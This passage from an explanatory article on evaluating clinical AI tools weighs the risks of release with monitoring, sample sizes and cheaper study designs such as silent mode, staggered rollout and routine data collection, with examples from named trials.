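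Release with monitoring does best on average, but it still carries a one in five chance of 3,000 extra failures before the network withdraws the tool. That risk might be acceptable if most failures are lingering coughs, but not if many are deaths. The network also has to recognize the harm within three months. It probably could, because the sample-size formula gives about 3,800 patients per group to detect a rise from 2% to 3%, or 5,700 when patients are grouped by clinician. But it would need a comparison group, which it won't have if it gives everyone the tool on the first day.

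### Cheaper designs

| Design | Why it costs less | What it gives up |
|---|---|---|
| Silent mode | Nobody's care changes, so the risk is low and there are no patients to follow up | How clinicians or patients respond to the output |
| Small user study before a large trial | A few dozen people can reveal common problems | Precise error rates and rare harms |
| Staggered rollout | The network was going to introduce the tool anyway | A lasting comparison group |
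| Trial that allows model updates | Researchers don't have to start again for each version | A precise result for any one version |
| Routine data collection | Staff or companies already record the outcomes | Events that nobody records |

A small user study is good value because common faults show up quickly. If a problem affects one user in ten, a test with 30 people has a 96% chance of revealing it at least once. At the Oxford study's rate, those participants would cost less than £70. Bean and colleagues ran three small pilots before their main study and rewrote their instructions as a result. They also began addressing participants as the patient instead of describing somebody else's symptoms. Finding such problems after recruiting 1,298 people would have been much more expensive.

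In a staggered rollout, clinics get the tool in random order, perhaps four of 16 each month, and the clinics still waiting are the comparison group. Every clinic gets the tool eventually, so managers who already believe it works accept the design more easily. The order has to be random because if the keenest clinics go first, their enthusiasm may look like an effect of the AI. Researchers must also compare clinics within the same month, or a flu outbreak could hide a benefit. Once the last clinic has the tool, slow harms such as clinicians losing skill become much harder to detect.

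A trial that allows updates would randomly assign clinicians to have the current version of the AI or none, under rules set in advance for when a new version may enter. A new version might first have to pass a benchmark and a week in silent mode, for example. The result would describe the product as patients actually meet it. But if five versions each cover a fifth of the patients, the confidence interval for any one of them is more than twice as wide as the overall interval. The researchers also need to log which version handled each visit. (Agweyu and colleagues list their model as the May 2025 release of GPT-4o, although they began enrolling patients on April 22, so the version may have changed during the trial.)

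Data from old trials can also help researchers test new models cheaply. Agweyu and colleagues plan to deposit anonymized records of what clinicians entered and what the AI advised, along with experts' scores for 2,000 visits. Penda and its software supplier will also let outside researchers use a copy of the system for a $700 setup fee and up to $500 a month. A team could run a newer model on the same visits for a few thousand dollars, but it wouldn't learn whether clinicians would have followed the new advice.

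Using routinely collected data saves the most staff time. According to IIHS, California has required companies testing self-driving cars to report crashes since 2014, seven years before the federal order. Researchers can use these reports without recruiting participants, if they clean the data and know how many miles the cars drove. In a clinic, the record system could count patients who come back, which would replace thousands of phone calls.

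The records would miss patients who went to another clinic or died at home. If they captured only half of all treatment failures, a fall from 2.0% to 1.5% would appear as a fall from 1.0% to 0.75%, and the number of patients needed per group would double to about 21,800. Using the records is still worthwhile when adding patients costs almost nothing, as long as the AI doesn't change where people seek care. If the AI sent more patients to a hospital that keeps separate records, the clinic would see fewer return visits and might mistake the drop for better treatment.
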